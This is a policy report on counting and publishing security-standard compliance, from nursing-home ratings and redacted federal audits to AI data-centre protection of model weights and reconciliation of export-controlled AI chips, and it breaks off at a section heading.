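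Checking the reports against hospital records leaves less doubt. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used Medicare hospital claims to find falls that had put residents in hospital. LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for residents, puts the number of these falls at 42,864 in the year to June 2023, so homes failed to report about 18,000. HHS OIG found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls, so a family that chose a home for its low fall rate may have chosen one that kept poor records.

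Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, found the same problem in older data on 13,179 homes, which had reported 60% of serious falls and 68% of serious pressure ulcers. Homes that reported less than half of their falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality, compared with 3.52 for homes that reported over 80%. Inspectors rated the first group lower, with an average of 2.69 compared with 2.84.

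It's unclear how much of this is deliberate. In states where homes reported more falls, they tended to report fewer pressure ulcers, which doesn't fit a simple split between honest and dishonest homes. But careless records and false ones have the same effect on the count, and a home that gains stars from carelessness has little reason to keep better records.

Managers can also game the "not applicable" mark. The antipsychotic measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, and nursing homes overreported that diagnosis. According to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, CMS announced in January 2023 that it would audit the diagnoses and lower the ratings of homes that had recorded them wrongly.

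### Why keep counting

Even an inflated rating can carry information. To separate the effect of a nursing home from the health of the patients who choose it, Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues (2019), in *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality*, used changes over time in how far patients lived from homes with different ratings. These changes affect where patients go but probably not how sick they are. Patients who went to higher-rated homes had lower mortality, fewer days in the home and fewer returns to hospital.

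Sites with neighbouring ratings can have almost the same outcomes. In *Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities*, the rate of return to hospital within 30 days was 23.4% for one-star homes and 21.8% for five-star homes, but homes with two, three and four stars were all at 22.7% or 22.8%. A rating like this can help pick out the best and worst homes, but it's nearly useless for ranking those in between.

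It is less clear whether publishing counts makes sites better. Several studies found improvements, including less use of physical restraints, after CMS began publishing in 2002, according to *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*. Homes report much of this data themselves, so some of the gains may not be real. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter*, found that the first report cards generally had no relation to quality, although homes with more competitors improved more.

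Without counts, an overseer would have to rely on anecdotes and recent news about individual sites, which is probably worse. The nursing-home evidence suggests tying money only to marks that a site's managers can't give themselves, such as inspection results or another organisation's records. Inspectors should return soonest to sites with excellent self-reports and poor inspection results.

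## Publishing results when the standards are sensitive

Publishing a list of the security standards each site fails helps legislators, journalists and staff ask why nobody has repaired a fence, but it also helps attackers choose a target.

An attacker needs to know both which site is weak and what the weakness is. Most restricted reporting publishes one of these facts and withholds the other. If exactly one of ten sites holding the same secret is weak, a thief who gets one attempt and picks a site at random has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the weak one.

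| What the overseer publishes | Thief's chance of picking the weak site |
|---|---|
| Each site's failures | 100% |
| Failures by region, with five sites in each | 20% |
| One total for all ten sites | 10% |
| Nothing | 10% |

A single total doesn't help a thief choose a site, but it can affect whether they try. A thief who reads that nine of the ten sites are weak knows that an attempt on a random site will probably succeed, so even a total is sensitive when most sites fail.

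### Two versions of one report

On August 9, 2017, GAO issued a restricted report on how four agencies assess the risks to their buildings. On October 26 it released a public version, *Federal Facility Security*, without the information the agencies considered sensitive.

GAO still publicly named the agencies and described their failings. None of the four fully followed the ISC standard. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Federal Aviation Administration looked for weaknesses at their buildings but did not assess threats or the consequences of an attack. GAO visited 13 facilities, but its public summary gives no results for individual facilities. Readers can therefore hold the agencies to account for their methods but not for the security of any particular building.

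GAO also reports publicly on whether agencies carry out its recommendations. CBP had fallen behind on assessing its roughly 215 buildings at the higher security levels. It cleared the backlog in 2018, partly by lowering the security level of 39 buildings, which gave it two more years to reassess each one. GAO recorded the recommendation as carried out. A lower level usually means fewer required protections, but outsiders can't check whether the 39 changes were justified without knowing which buildings they were.

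GAO publishes a list of its restricted reports so that the public knows they exist. Report numbers ending in C are for classified reports, and those ending in SU are for reports with controlled unclassified information, which the government protects but does not classify. In the 2017 pair, the restricted report is GAO-17-605SU and the public one is GAO-18-72. In December 2018 the list had 38 reports for fiscal year 2018. Members of Congress can ask GAO's congressional office for copies, and other people can file a request.

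The titles alone can be informative. *Presidential Security: Vetting of Individuals and Secure Areas at Mar-a-Lago*, one of those on the list, names the site. Another discloses the main finding, that the Internal Revenue Service needed to fix deficiencies in how it protected taxpayers' data.

### Redaction

An auditor can also publish the original report with the sensitive parts blacked out. The GSA Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) did this with A240039, its March 2026 audit of security fixtures in GSA buildings. It blacked out the deficiencies, the cities, the number of buildings visited and the appendices with results for each building. Of the four numbers a reader needs to judge an audit, the public version gives only the total number of sites, 8,621.

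The remaining text is mostly about causes. One building manager told the auditors that "GSA never manages security in buildings", although GSA's rules give its staff security duties. Another believed that the largest tenant had taken over security, but GSA's records showed no such arrangement. A legislator can use this to question GSA about training, but can't tell whether the auditors found problems at a few of the buildings they visited or at most of them.

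Redaction is also easy to get wrong. In the methods appendix, GSA OIG blacked out the number of GSA regions the auditors visited, but the introduction gives the number as five.

Sometimes the office withholds the full report and publishes a short summary. GSA OIG's *Facility Security Inspection of a High-Risk GSA Building* (2026) does not name the building but lists the types of failure, including distorted camera footage, unsecured vehicle entrances and inadequate guard stations. Inspectors visited once with notice and once without, and on the unannounced visit they also found sensitive information left unattended.

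The summary of GSA OIG's *Audit of a GSA Information Technology System* gives little more than the number of findings (three) and recommendations (four). It omits the total number of requirements.

### Coded site names

HHS OIG identified by letter the five sites it audited in the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of vaccines, medicines and emergency supplies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) ran the stockpile. HHS OIG judged physical security adequate at all five sites. Its *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security Over Stockpile Site A* also reports some errors in that site's inventory records. HHS OIG judged the records adequate at the other four sites, including Site C, which it covered in another report.

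For HHS OIG's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2024), auditors looked for 100 items at Site B and found every one where the records placed it. Staff had finished a full count about two weeks earlier, so the records were probably at their most accurate. HHS OIG's 2025 report of the same title gives the same result for 85 items at Site D. Auditors visited the last site in the series in March 2025, according to HHS OIG's *Physical Security and Inventory Review of Stockpile Site E*.

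If the office keeps the same letters in future audits, readers can see whether Site A corrects its records. The reports on Sites B and D don't give the total number of stockpile sites, so readers can't tell what share of them the audits cover.

A code such as "Site B" protects a site only if the rest of the report doesn't describe the site too closely. HHS OIG reported that Site B has a motorised main gate, a wrought-iron fence and armed patrols, and that auditors were there from June 3 to 7, 2024. Someone who suspects that a warehouse belongs to the stockpile could compare its fence with the description, and a neighbour who noticed the auditors could match the dates. "A perimeter fence" and "mid-2024" would have been just as useful to the public.

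### Totals without site names

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report to two congressional committees every year in classified and unclassified form. The public part of NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives totals of 162 security inspections in 2025 and 64 findings, but does not link any finding to a site. The details of each finding are in a nonpublic enclosure.

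Published totals let readers follow a trend and question it. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 gives 180 inspections and 123 findings, or 0.68 findings per inspection. The next year, the rate fell to 0.40. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that its procedures require, so some of the drop may come from inspectors checking fewer items.

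The causes are hard to separate in the figures for equipment testing and maintenance at power plants. Completed inspections fell from 34 in 2024 to 15, and findings fell from ten to one. At the 2024 rate, 15 inspections would have produced four or five findings. Either plants improved, or inspectors caught a smaller share of the problems, or both.

The NRC also stages mock attacks at each site every three years. It rated 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It classified the findings from both ineffective exercises as "Green", its label for very low security significance. Readers can challenge the "Green" label without knowing which sites' guards failed.

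The Federal Select Agent Program, which registers some high-containment laboratories, also publishes totals. According to APHIS, the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency, the program's 2024 annual report covers the numbers of registered organisations and inspections, observations about compliance, and reported thefts, losses and releases. The program describes registered laboratories as compliant overall.

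The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it sent 88% of its 164 final inspection reports for 2025 within its goal of 30 business days. Someone who lives next to a registered laboratory can learn from these figures how promptly inspectors send their reports, but not whether that laboratory passed.

Breaking failures down by type is more useful and usually reveals little about individual sites. ExecutiveGov reported that nearly 60% of recorded violations among contractors cleared for classified work were data spills, in which classified information appears on an unclassified system, and 11.5% involved improper storage. Congress can see from these figures which problem deserves attention, but an attacker can't tell which contractor to approach.

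### Limited disclosure by international bodies

International inspectors also depend on the cooperation of the governments they inspect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation safety and security. It publishes each country's safety scores in areas such as pilot licensing and airworthiness, but it keeps security results from the public and shares limited information about them with other member governments.

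The distinction makes sense, because a bomber can exploit poor baggage screening, whereas poor pilot licensing endangers passengers without helping an attacker. But passengers can then compare countries only on safety, not on security.

Each year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its conclusions for groups of countries, and gives its Board of Governors a confidential Safeguards Implementation Report with much more detail. In the public statement, the IAEA concludes for some countries that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For many others it concludes this only about *declared* nuclear material, which means it has not reached a conclusion about material that a country might have failed to report.

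### How a total can identify a site

A published count can help identify a site even when the overseer leaves out its name, most simply when the group has very few members. The NRC recorded three violations in 2025 at the two fuel plants it oversees that handle highly enriched uranium, and it names both plants in the same report. At least one plant must therefore have had two or more violations, and each company can subtract its own number from three to get the other's. All three violations were at the lowest of four severity levels, so the harm is probably small, but the same arithmetic would work for serious ones.

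The NRC figures for 2024 include an even smaller group. Inspectors completed one inspection of how a power plant protects sensitive security documents, and they recorded one finding. Anyone who learns which plant they inspected will know that it had the finding.

Even in a large group, a combined result reveals how each site did if every site had the same result. All 30 VA facilities that GAO tested failed its blade test, so anyone who knows that a particular hospital was one of them also knows that it failed.

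Sometimes another public record identifies the unnamed site. The NRC had one power-plant finding above Green in 2024, and it publishes a table showing which plants have such findings. It deliberately tells the public which plant has a more serious problem but not what the problem is. The NRC also rates each reactor's overall performance. For 2024 it put 85 of the 94 operating reactors in its highest category and nine in the next, according to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025).

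Readers can sometimes work out one site's result by comparing successive reports. Suppose the agency with 40 sites publishes a running total. In March it reports that auditors have visited 12 sites and three have failed the fence standard. In April it reports 13 sites visited and four failures. If a local newspaper mentions that auditors were at site 33 that month, anyone who compares the two reports can tell that site 33 failed the fence standard.

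The NRC avoids this partly by reporting once a year. It has disclosed that the mock-attack inspection at River Bend, a power plant in Louisiana, was delayed from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. A quarterly table with few other inspections could reveal River Bend's result, but a yearly total combines it with the results of other plants.

### Making totals safer

The easiest remedy is for the overseer to use categories broad enough that every published group has at least, say, five sites. Blanking out the small groups isn't enough, as this invented table shows.

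| Region | Sites visited | Sites failing the fence standard |
|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | 4 |
| South | 15 | 5 |
| West | 10 | 2 |
| Islands | 1 | Withheld |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

The three published regions account for 11 of the 12 failures, so readers can work out that the site on the islands failed. If the overseer merges the islands with the west and reports 3 failures among 11 sites, readers can no longer work this out. Merging also makes it harder to see which region needs help, so the overseer should merge only as much as the minimum group size requires.

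Delaying publication is another remedy, but it works only if managers make repairs in the meantime. The Federal Protective Service's records suggest that they often don't, so a list of the weaknesses it found would probably still have been useful to an attacker a year later. Delay also makes the results less useful to the public. GSA OIG finished its site visits for the fixtures audit in October 2024 and published the report 17 months later.

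Publishing details is safer once the auditor has confirmed the repair, and the public can then see what went wrong and how long the site took to fix it. But if several sites share the fault, the overseer should wait until all of them have fixed it. Otherwise, attackers who read that site 7 has replaced a faulty alarm can look for the same model elsewhere.

A rule that keeps a failure secret until it is repaired also rewards managers who never repair it. An overseer can counter this by setting a deadline. When a repair is overdue, the overseer gives the site's name to a legislative committee and adds one to the public total of overdue repairs. This puts pressure on the managers without telling an attacker which site has the failure.

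### Protecting the audit record

None of these methods helps if the full table of results behind the counts leaks. That table is more useful to an attacker than any single inspection report because it shows which site is weakest.

On October 27, 2026, GSA's inspector general reported that 116 sensitive files in the agency's Google Drive were open to every GSA user, including contractors. More than half held physical security information, and the files included floor plans and details of building vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive*. The inspector general's office had blacked out this kind of information in its public audit in March. GSA found no sign of malicious intent or that anyone outside the agency had seen the files.

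The 116 files came from a limited search of a drive with an estimated 2.5 million documents, so there may be many more like them. GSA had spent $7.8 million on software meant to catch such files. The software could only handle files up to 15 megabytes, and its search terms missed variants of "for official use only", which appeared in about a third of the 116. GSA couldn't show that it had fully completed any yearly review of those terms from 2015 through 2024.

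GSA's inspector general had already warned the agency about the problem in April 2025, when courthouse blueprints were among the exposed files, and sent another alert that October. In the April case, nine of the 15 files in one shared folder were labeled as controlled information, according to Axios' *Sensitive docs made available to entire agency under Biden, Trump* (2025).

Labels are an unreliable safeguard because staff apply them inconsistently. In November 2026 the inspector general reported on 11 closed contracts at GSA's buildings service and found sensitive documents with wrong or missing labels, according to FedScoop's *Government’s landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information*.

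Keeping files inside an agency is little protection if thousands of people can open them, since an attacker needs only one dishonest employee or stolen login. In MeriTalk's *DHS Breach and GSA Audit Highlight Risks to Personnel and Operations*, security executive Alissa Knight suggests that agencies ask how much sensitive information one compromised identity could expose. A sensible precaution for an audit office is to store results under site codes and keep the key that matches codes to names in a separate system with far fewer users. The office should also log who opens the table and delete working copies when the audit ends.

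### Whether secrecy shields poor performance

Critics of restricted reporting can point out that the audited agency often helps decide what the public sees. GAO's list covers reports whose contents the audited agencies determined to be classified or controlled. An agency with an embarrassing result therefore has a reason to call it sensitive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision was honest.

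Problems can also persist for years while details about them are redacted. In January 2020 GSA's inspector general reported significant security weaknesses at child-care centres in GSA buildings. In September 2024 it found that the agency had not effectively addressed the recommendations. The 2026 audit recounts both reports but redacts the number of centres. Parents can learn that the problem lasted more than four years but not whether it affected their child's centre.

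Secrecy also does little to protect weaknesses that any visitor can see. An attacker can walk into a hospital and notice that it has no metal detector, so withholding that fact mostly keeps it from people who might complain. Secrecy is much easier to justify for faults hidden from visitors, such as a dead alarm or a camera that records nothing.

Private oversight by legislators is a limited substitute for publication, though defenders of secrecy argue that the public doesn't need the details as long as somebody independent has them. Members of Congress can request GAO's restricted reports, and two committees receive the classified version of the NRC's results. Legislators can question officials in private and change budgets. But they have little time for any one programme, and they can't cite restricted findings in a public hearing or explain them to voters. Few would spend much effort on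 a failure that their constituents will never hear about.

Independent auditors are the other safeguard, because they can visit sites, read the full record and tell the public whether the agency's summary is fair. However, they can usually only recommend repairs, not order them. GSA's inspector general had full access and issued five reports on security problems in GSA buildings between January 2020 and October 2024, yet its 2026 audit still found deficient fixtures.

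Publicity may add some pressure on an agency to act. VA sent GAO its plan to carry out the full ISC standard about two months after GAO published its covert tests. VA might have sent the plan anyway, since GAO was also making recommendations to it directly. Still, GAO showed that an auditor can publish a damning total without giving attackers a list of targets.

The auditor is better placed than the audited agency to decide what to withhold. The agency should be able to object, because it may know of a danger the auditor has missed, but it should have to explain how an attacker could use each item it wants withheld, so that embarrassment doesn't pass as a security reason.

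## Counting security standards met at AI data centres

Auditors who count security standards at an AI data centre, or *compute facility*, mostly check how well it protects a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training a model can be very expensive (nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, by one estimate), but running it afterwards is cheap. The US research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief with the weights could use a model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

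The site may also hold training code and chips. Code is hard to protect by guarding a building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how of this kind sits in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. An attacker could also tamper with chips, cables or cooling equipment before anyone installs them.

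One model often has copies at several sites. RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service, and installation on another organisation's premises. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, researchers sometimes still keep weights outside data centres, on their own hardware and laptops. RAND warns that good security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists, and the chance that at least one site is weak rises with the number of copies.

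Model weights take up terabytes, so a site can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and a site caps its outgoing data at 10 megabits a second. Copying the model out would take about 18.5 days. If three sites hold the same weights, each with its own 10-megabit cap, a thief with access to all three can take a third of the file from each and finish in about six days. All three sites still meet the standard, even though stealing the model now takes a third of the time. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work without getting in the way of legitimate use.

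### What the usual certificates cover

Data centre operators and AI developers mostly point to four general security standards. None of them certifies a building as such.

| Standard | What it covers | How parts get left out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on a company's controls over a system it describes | The company defines the system and can leave out subcontractors, such as a landlord |
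| ISO 27001 | An organisation's way of managing information security | A scope statement sets which activities and locations count |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service that US agencies use | Only what lies inside the service's authorisation boundary counts |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Nothing by itself, as it is a catalogue of protections | Each user picks a baseline from the catalogue and adjusts it |

An ISO 27001 certificate covers only what its scope statement includes, so a company can hold a valid certificate for its head office while its largest data centre falls outside the scope. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, the more thorough kind, covers how controls worked over a past period, so a report for the year to March can't cover racks that a tenant installed the following June.

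Full scope wouldn't solve everything, because the standards predate large AI training clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from a US think tank, compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training leading models. It concluded that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that they miss several things in this one:

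- Ordinary data centre security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the site. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between the chips, and the links between them have no points where security equipment can inspect the traffic.
- Servers contain small controllers that let administrators manage them remotely. An attacker who takes over the management network can spread across the whole cluster.
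- During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which let them restart after a failure. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't cover access to it well enough.
- Few standards outside classified work deal adequately with electromagnetic and other signals that equipment gives off, which a capable spy could pick up.

The auditor's table has no columns for these. A site could score 100% on the listed standards even if nobody had asked who can copy its checkpoints. The foundation recommends starting from the high-impact list in NIST's catalogue and writing an *overlay*, which adapts existing requirements and adds new ones for a particular setting.

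*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, examines threats to the computing environment and suggests protections. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related effort, so an auditor's checklist based on the draft alone would miss these areas. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. These also focus more on the platform than the building.

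### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report instead defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably stop, and suggests measures for each. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The last column gives the number of measures in RAND's overview tables.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 26 |
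| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 40 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 40 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 41 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 17 |

That makes 164 measures, although some are stricter versions of earlier ones. Counting how many a site meets would be a poor way to rate it. SL5 adds the fewest measures, but these include a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security, which are far harder to achieve than the screen locks in SL1.

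A count by site can also hide poor physical security, because only 13 of the 164 measures concern the physical security of the place where the model weights are kept. Many of the others, such as staff training and incident response, describe the whole company and would get the same mark at every site. A site that failed all 13 physical measures and met the rest would score 92%. It would make more sense to mark company-wide measures once and give each site a separate count of the measures that can differ between sites.

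RAND didn't intend the lists as a compliance regime, and an organisation may reach the same goal by other means. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and data centre companies, has since published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 and borrows building rules from the US government's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

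The draft suits a per-facility audit because a developer's protected network may span several facilities, and each one has to meet all the requirements. Each *weight enclave*, an isolated area whose machines can read the weights directly, has to stay inside one building. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

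The draft is a weaker basis for counting because the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits each facility. An overseer who relied on that accreditation would be relying on a self-report, however strict the requirements were.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about SL5 facilities that only run finished models, concluding that builders could start on them today with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres, so auditors may soon have several lists of standards to choose from.

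### Three sites and three certificates

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own campus, does research on it in a hall leased from a data centre landlord, and serves customers from a rented cloud region. All three sites store the same weights, but a different organisation holds the evidence an auditor needs at each one.

| Evidence | Own campus | Leased hall | Rented cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
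| Physical access | Developer | Landlord for the building, developer for its own racks | Cloud provider |
| Networks | Developer | Developer, apart from the landlord's building systems | Provider for the equipment, developer for its accounts and settings |
| Staff vetting | Developer | Landlord for guards and technicians, developer for its own staff and contractors | Provider for its staff, developer for engineers who log in |

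Each site has a certificate. The developer's ISO 27001 certificate covers "model development at the campus". The landlord's SOC 2 report covers guards, doors, power and cooling. The cloud provider has a FedRAMP authorisation for the service the developer rents.

The auditor has 12 standards, four for each kind of evidence, and checks which of them fall within the scope of some certificate.

| Standards in scope | Own campus | Leased hall | Rented cloud region |
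|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Networks | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Staff vetting | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The certificates cover 28 of the 36 cells, or 78%. Nobody has examined the other eight, so even if every certificate is accurate, it is unknown whether those standards are met. Six of the eight are at the leased hall. The landlord's report excludes the developer's racks, and the developer's certificate covers only the campus. Nobody has checked the network in the hall or the contractors who replace failed servers there, although those servers hold the same weights as the campus. The other two cells are for the developer's own cloud settings, such as who may read the weights.

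The developer could truthfully announce that all three of its sites are certified, even though eight cells have not been examined. An auditor should collect the scope documents before looking at any results, mark those cells "not examined" and ask who can fill them. The developer could extend its ISO 27001 scope to the hall and the cloud accounts. To cover the landlord's part, it needs a right to inspect in the lease, which is much easier to get before signing.

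This kind of gap is probably common. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on 21 experts and found that one of the most urgent areas to improve is weaknesses whose defence is spread across several vendors and providers. A landlord has little reason to look for problems in a tenant's racks, and the tenant may assume that a well-guarded building keeps the racks secure.

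### What state laws require at the end of 2026

Illinois will be the first of three US states with similar AI safety laws to require independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

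The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and meets the law's other transparency requirements. The framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so two developers could both pass with very different security. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

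The audit report must cover whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, its internal controls and the audit's methods. The law doesn't require a count of standards, a visit to a data centre or results by site. A developer can limit the auditor to reading documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials receive the redacted copy.

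California's SB 53 was a model for the Illinois and New York laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires a framework with much the same contents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. None of the three laws requires results by site.

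These laws won't give the states a register of sites either. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file the address of their main place of business and of each office in the state. A data centre outside the state wouldn't be listed, and one inside it might not count as an office.

The incident rules also leave a gap. In Illinois and New York, the part of the critical safety incident definition that covers unauthorised access to weights applies only if the access results in death or injury. If a thief copied the weights from the leased hall and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it unless another part of the definition applied. Both states allow 72 hours for a report, while California generally allows 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

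New York may go further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would require regulators to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. That would give auditors a common list of standards, although the bill doesn't mention data centres.

### What developers publish and withhold

Developers publish safety frameworks, and many companies publicise their certificates. An ISO 27001 certificate usually shows its scope and dates. A SOC 2 report has far more detail, including the auditor's tests and any exceptions found, but companies normally share it only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. Outsiders are therefore likely to see a certificate but not the detailed test results.

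RAND found in 2024 that developers' frameworks tied stronger security to more capable models but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. The speaker in *Security* described RAND's security levels, then gave a personal estimate because the facts were "not publicly stated anywhere". Breaches can also stay private. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government.

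Developers have good reasons to withhold network designs, unrepaired faults and the locations of weight copies. They would find it harder to justify withholding how many sites hold the weights, how many of those an outsider examined and against which standards. Three sites are too few for a developer to publish its failures safely, but a regulator could publish a combined total for several developers.

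### Signed reports from the hardware

An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI data centres change constantly and need automated logging. One proposal is to have the equipment itself produce evidence that an outsider can check at any time. It builds on *attestation*, which some chips already support:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
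2. The auditor sends the chip a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint together with the number.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

Another existing technology, *confidential computing*, runs code in a protected area of the chip and can prove which code is running there. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending these tools to a whole data centre and adding cameras that reveal tampering and door controls whose records outsiders can verify. A developer could then continuously prove that it meets a requirement, ideally without revealing the model weights.

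Signed reports would suit some standards very well. Suppose the leased hall should have 10,000 chips with up-to-date firmware. When the auditor requests reports, 9,700 chips report up-to-date firmware, 200 report old firmware and 100 don't reply. The hall's score is 97% of the chips expected, or 98% of those that replied. The chips that didn't reply may be broken, since Guo and Tomlinson describe daily hardware failures in large AI data centres, but somebody may also have removed them, so an inspector still has to look. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually inspect data centres to verify that nobody has tampered with the chips or their security features.

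Physical access is the hardest problem, because an auditor may have to treat the site's owner as a possible cheat, and the owner controls the chips. Current commercial protections mainly guard a customer's data against other software on the machine, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for these protections exclude physical attacks. They also note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in a separate processor, so the chip alone can't attest to everything.

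Cameras and logs have simpler weaknesses. A signature can show that nobody edited the footage, but not what happened out of frame. A door log records which badge opened the door, but someone else may have been holding it. No signed report can show that an employer vetted its staff properly, so an auditor would need personnel records and interviews to fill in that part of the table.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Records that cloud providers already keep for billing are ready to use, but they cover only one provider at a time. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari argues for *tamper-evident* hardware, which shows traces of interference, since no chip can be made secure against a determined state. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, and both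 methods require someone to visit and check for tampering.

The obstacles Aarne identified in 2025 were that developers still had to build many of the protocols and that there were no precise standards for what a site should prove. Until those protocols and standards exist, a regulator can't require signed evidence from every site, and two data centres that both advertise "attestation" may be proving different things.

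## Counting AI chips across data centres

Export controls limit where a product may go and who may use it. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a rack of Nvidia chips that is legal in Malaysia can be illegal in Shanghai. To check compliance, an auditor has to locate and count every chip. Counting the security standards a site meets is not enough, because a site could meet all 25 and still have lost a thousand chips.

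### Reconciling a stock of chips

To *reconcile* a stock, an auditor compares what is listed in the records with what inspectors find. Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia has imported 10,000 chips, and auditors look for them at its four data centres.

| Where the chips are | Chips | Share of imports |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at site 1 | 3,500 | 35% |
| Installed at site 2 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Installed at site 3 | 2,000 | 20% |
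| Installed at site 4 | 1,000 | 10% |
| In unopened boxes at site 4 | 600 | 6% |
| Not found | 400 | 4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% |

The company could say that it has accounted for 96% of its chips, but auditors have seen only 90%. The 600 chips that make up the difference are in unopened boxes and belong under "not examined" until somebody opens them.

The auditor should open every box, because a few full boxes don't show that the rest are full, just as a few clean site visits don't show that every site on a register complies. If the 600 chips are in 75 boxes of eight and ten boxes opened at random are all full, up to 18 of the others could still be empty, which would mean another 144 missing chips.

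The 400 missing chips may have an innocent explanation. If the company returned 150 faulty chips and the maker sent 150 replacements, customs recorded 150 extra imports although the company's stock did not grow. The company may also have legally sold some chips to a neighbour. An auditor should ask for documents supporting each explanation and report how many chips remain unexplained.

The starting figure of 10,000 may also be inaccurate. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. Nvidia's own sales list may therefore be incomplete. Customs records are a better source if importers declared the goods correctly. Signed contracts are less reliable because they include orders that never arrived.

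### Chips that move between counts

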